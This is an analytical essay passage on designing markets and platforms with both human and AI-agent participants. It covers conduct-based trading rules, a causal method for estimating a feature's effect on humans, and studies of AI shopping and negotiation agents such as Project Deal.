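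With proof of personhood, participants would show that they are real and distinct people, ideally without revealing their identities. This could stop someone from registering 10,000 fake customers to collect referral bonuses. But a person could pass the test and then hand the account to an agent, so the proof wouldn't show whether a person or an agent makes the decisions.

### Rules that apply to conduct

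A designer can base the rules on what participants do rather than on whether they are people or AI agents. In the road example, the toll could depend on the distance a car keeps from the one in front, so that a person who drove as close as an autonomous car would pay the same. This toll would be precise, but the designer would have to measure the distance, and it might encourage people to drive dangerously close.

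The German trading law combined labels with rules on conduct. It made exchanges charge for excessive use of their systems, and the Frankfurt exchange also limited the volume of orders relative to trades. For each security, the exchange adds up the shares in all the orders a member enters, changes or cancels in a month. The member can be sanctioned if this total exceeds a limit, which rises with the member's trades.

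Every member also gets a basic allowance, which in 2013 was 500 million shares a month for each German stock. It would take 2.5 million customers, each placing and cancelling an order for 100 shares, to use up a broker's allowance. The rule therefore mostly doesn't affect people, and the exchange doesn't have to identify them. The exchange also gave members two months of daily reports before any penalties applied, so slow and fast learners had the same time to adjust.

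Even this rule needed categories. Market makers, who have to keep updating their quotes, got twice the basic allowance. Without such exceptions, a conduct rule can penalise useful behaviour, as when Canada's message fee raised some traders' costs. A participant might also stay under a limit by splitting its activity across several accounts.

MiFID II allows fees based on how participants behave and on the trading technique they use. Exchange fees must be non-discriminatory, but countries may let exchanges charge more for cancelled orders and charge more to participants who cancel a large share of their orders. Countries may also permit higher fees for anyone using a high-frequency technique, because of the extra load on the exchange's systems.

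### Measuring the effect on people without identifying them

Even a designer who wants one rule for everyone may need to know how that rule affects people. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) proposes a method for platforms that can only estimate the probability that each account is human.

Suppose a new feature raises people's activity by 0.5 and lowers agents' activity by 0.4. The average effect is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32 in a group that is 80% human, and −0.22 in one that is 20% human. The effect rises by 0.54 as the human share rises by 60 percentage points. Extending this linear trend by another 20 points gives 0.50, the effect in a group with only people, without identifying which members are people and which are agents.

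Users also affect one another, so the full method has to allow for spillovers. It models a group's average outcome in each round as

d_H q + d_A (1 − q) + [t_H q + t_A (1 − q)] s + aS + bY + cSY

Here q is the group's expected share of humans, and s is the share of the group that receives the feature. S is the share of all users who receive it, and Y is the average outcome across the platform in the previous round. The numbers d_H and d_A are baseline levels for humans and agents, t_H and t_A are the direct effects of the feature, and a, b and c capture spillovers. The designer proceeds as follows:

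1. Give the feature to randomly chosen users in each round, and vary the share who get it over time.
2. Sort users by their probability of being human. Within each band, form groups that received the feature for different numbers of rounds, without looking at outcomes.
3. Calculate each group's average probability of being human, the share that received the feature and the average outcome in every round.
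4. Find the seven unknown numbers that best fit all the groups' outcomes.
5. Use the fitted equation to predict outcomes if everybody had the feature and if nobody did. Keep the platform's real mixture when calculating spillovers, but set q to 1 for the outcome of interest. The difference is the estimated effect on people.

Overman and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true effect as the population grows, provided their assumptions hold. The probabilities must be accurate on average, a user's type must not change, and the groups must vary enough in both composition and exposure. The fitted equation also uses the same spillover numbers for every group, so the estimate could be wrong if other users' activity influences people more than it influences agents.

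The method was tested on a simulated dating platform with 100 "humans" and 100 bots, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompts described the humans as generally optimistic and the bots as cynical. The feature replaced one of the four discussions on a user's page with a success story about a couple who had met on the platform. The outcome was the number of discussions a user liked or replied to.

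The story raised the humans' activity by 0.505 and lowered the bots' by 0.418, so the average across all users rose by only 0.043. Standard methods gave estimates near zero, even when applied only to users who were probably human. With a classifier that mislabeled about 2% of users, the new method was off by an average of 0.037 across the 12 rounds of the experiment.

The result is promising, but no people took part, and the probabilities weren't as accurate as the method assumes. When 2% of users were misjudged, a typical human got a probability of being human of about 0.8, although nearly every user with that score was human. In the simple example above, treating an all-human group as 80% human and an all-agent group as 20% human would give an effect of 0.8 instead of 0.5. The error in the simulation was much smaller, so other errors may have offset this one.

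The method also doesn't model slow learning, because the direct effect on people is the same in every round. An early estimate could therefore separate people from agents correctly and still miss most of people's eventual response.

### Giving slow users an agent

Instead of writing separate rules, a designer could try to make people faster by giving them agents. Software as good as the automated users in the first section's example would remove nearly all of the transition cost for a person who delegated to it. Smart thermostats helped households in a similar way.

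However, a fast agent can misjudge what its owner wants, and a large error soon outweighs the benefit of speed. Suppose the agent settles at 80 units instead of 60. That costs the owner 5 a day until somebody corrects it, and after about six months the owner would have been better off adjusting slowly by hand. If the agent is off by only 5 units, the owner remains better off with it for more than eight years.

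AI shopping agents have made errors of this kind. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave several models a simulated shop page with eight products in two rows. A product's position strongly affected whether an agent chose it. They estimated that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one 37% of the time and the bottom-right one 4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the top-left one only 11% of the time. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference.

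When one product had a slightly higher rating than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time. The models tested are from 2025, and newer models in the study generally made fewer mistakes, so current agents probably choose better.

A new model version can also change an agent's behavior without any action by the agent's owner. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top one. Sellers can adapt to agents too. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the shopping agents, which raised the products' market shares by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Delegating therefore spares slow users from tracking prices, but they may still need to notice when the agent's behavior changes.

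Anthropic's Project Deal tested delegation by having AI agents trade people's real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated with the other agents without consulting its owner. The agents ran on fixed models, and the experiment didn't test whether they learned.

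Anthropic ran four versions of the market with the same people. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The widely reported 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, come from one of the all-Opus markets, the only one of the four in which people exchanged the goods.

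The comparison between strong and weak agents comes mostly from the mixed markets. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got an average of $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each gap is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. Over five or six deals, a person with Haiku would lose roughly $14, in addition to missing some deals. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

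People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them, and Anthropic concludes that those with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. They had more chance to notice than most customers would, because the survey showed them their results from all four markets. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because the sample was small. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus, and statistical significance would have required at least 20.

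People who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't pay significantly less, and they didn't sell for significantly more once their higher asking prices were taken into account. A designer who relies on delegation therefore can't expect users to detect a weak agent or make up for it with better instructions. The designer could instead compare how different agents perform on the same task, as Anthropic did by running several markets at once.

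Project Deal doesn't show whether people do better by delegating to agents than by bargaining themselves, because it had no comparison group that traded without agents. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, but 46% of those asked said they would pay for a similar service.
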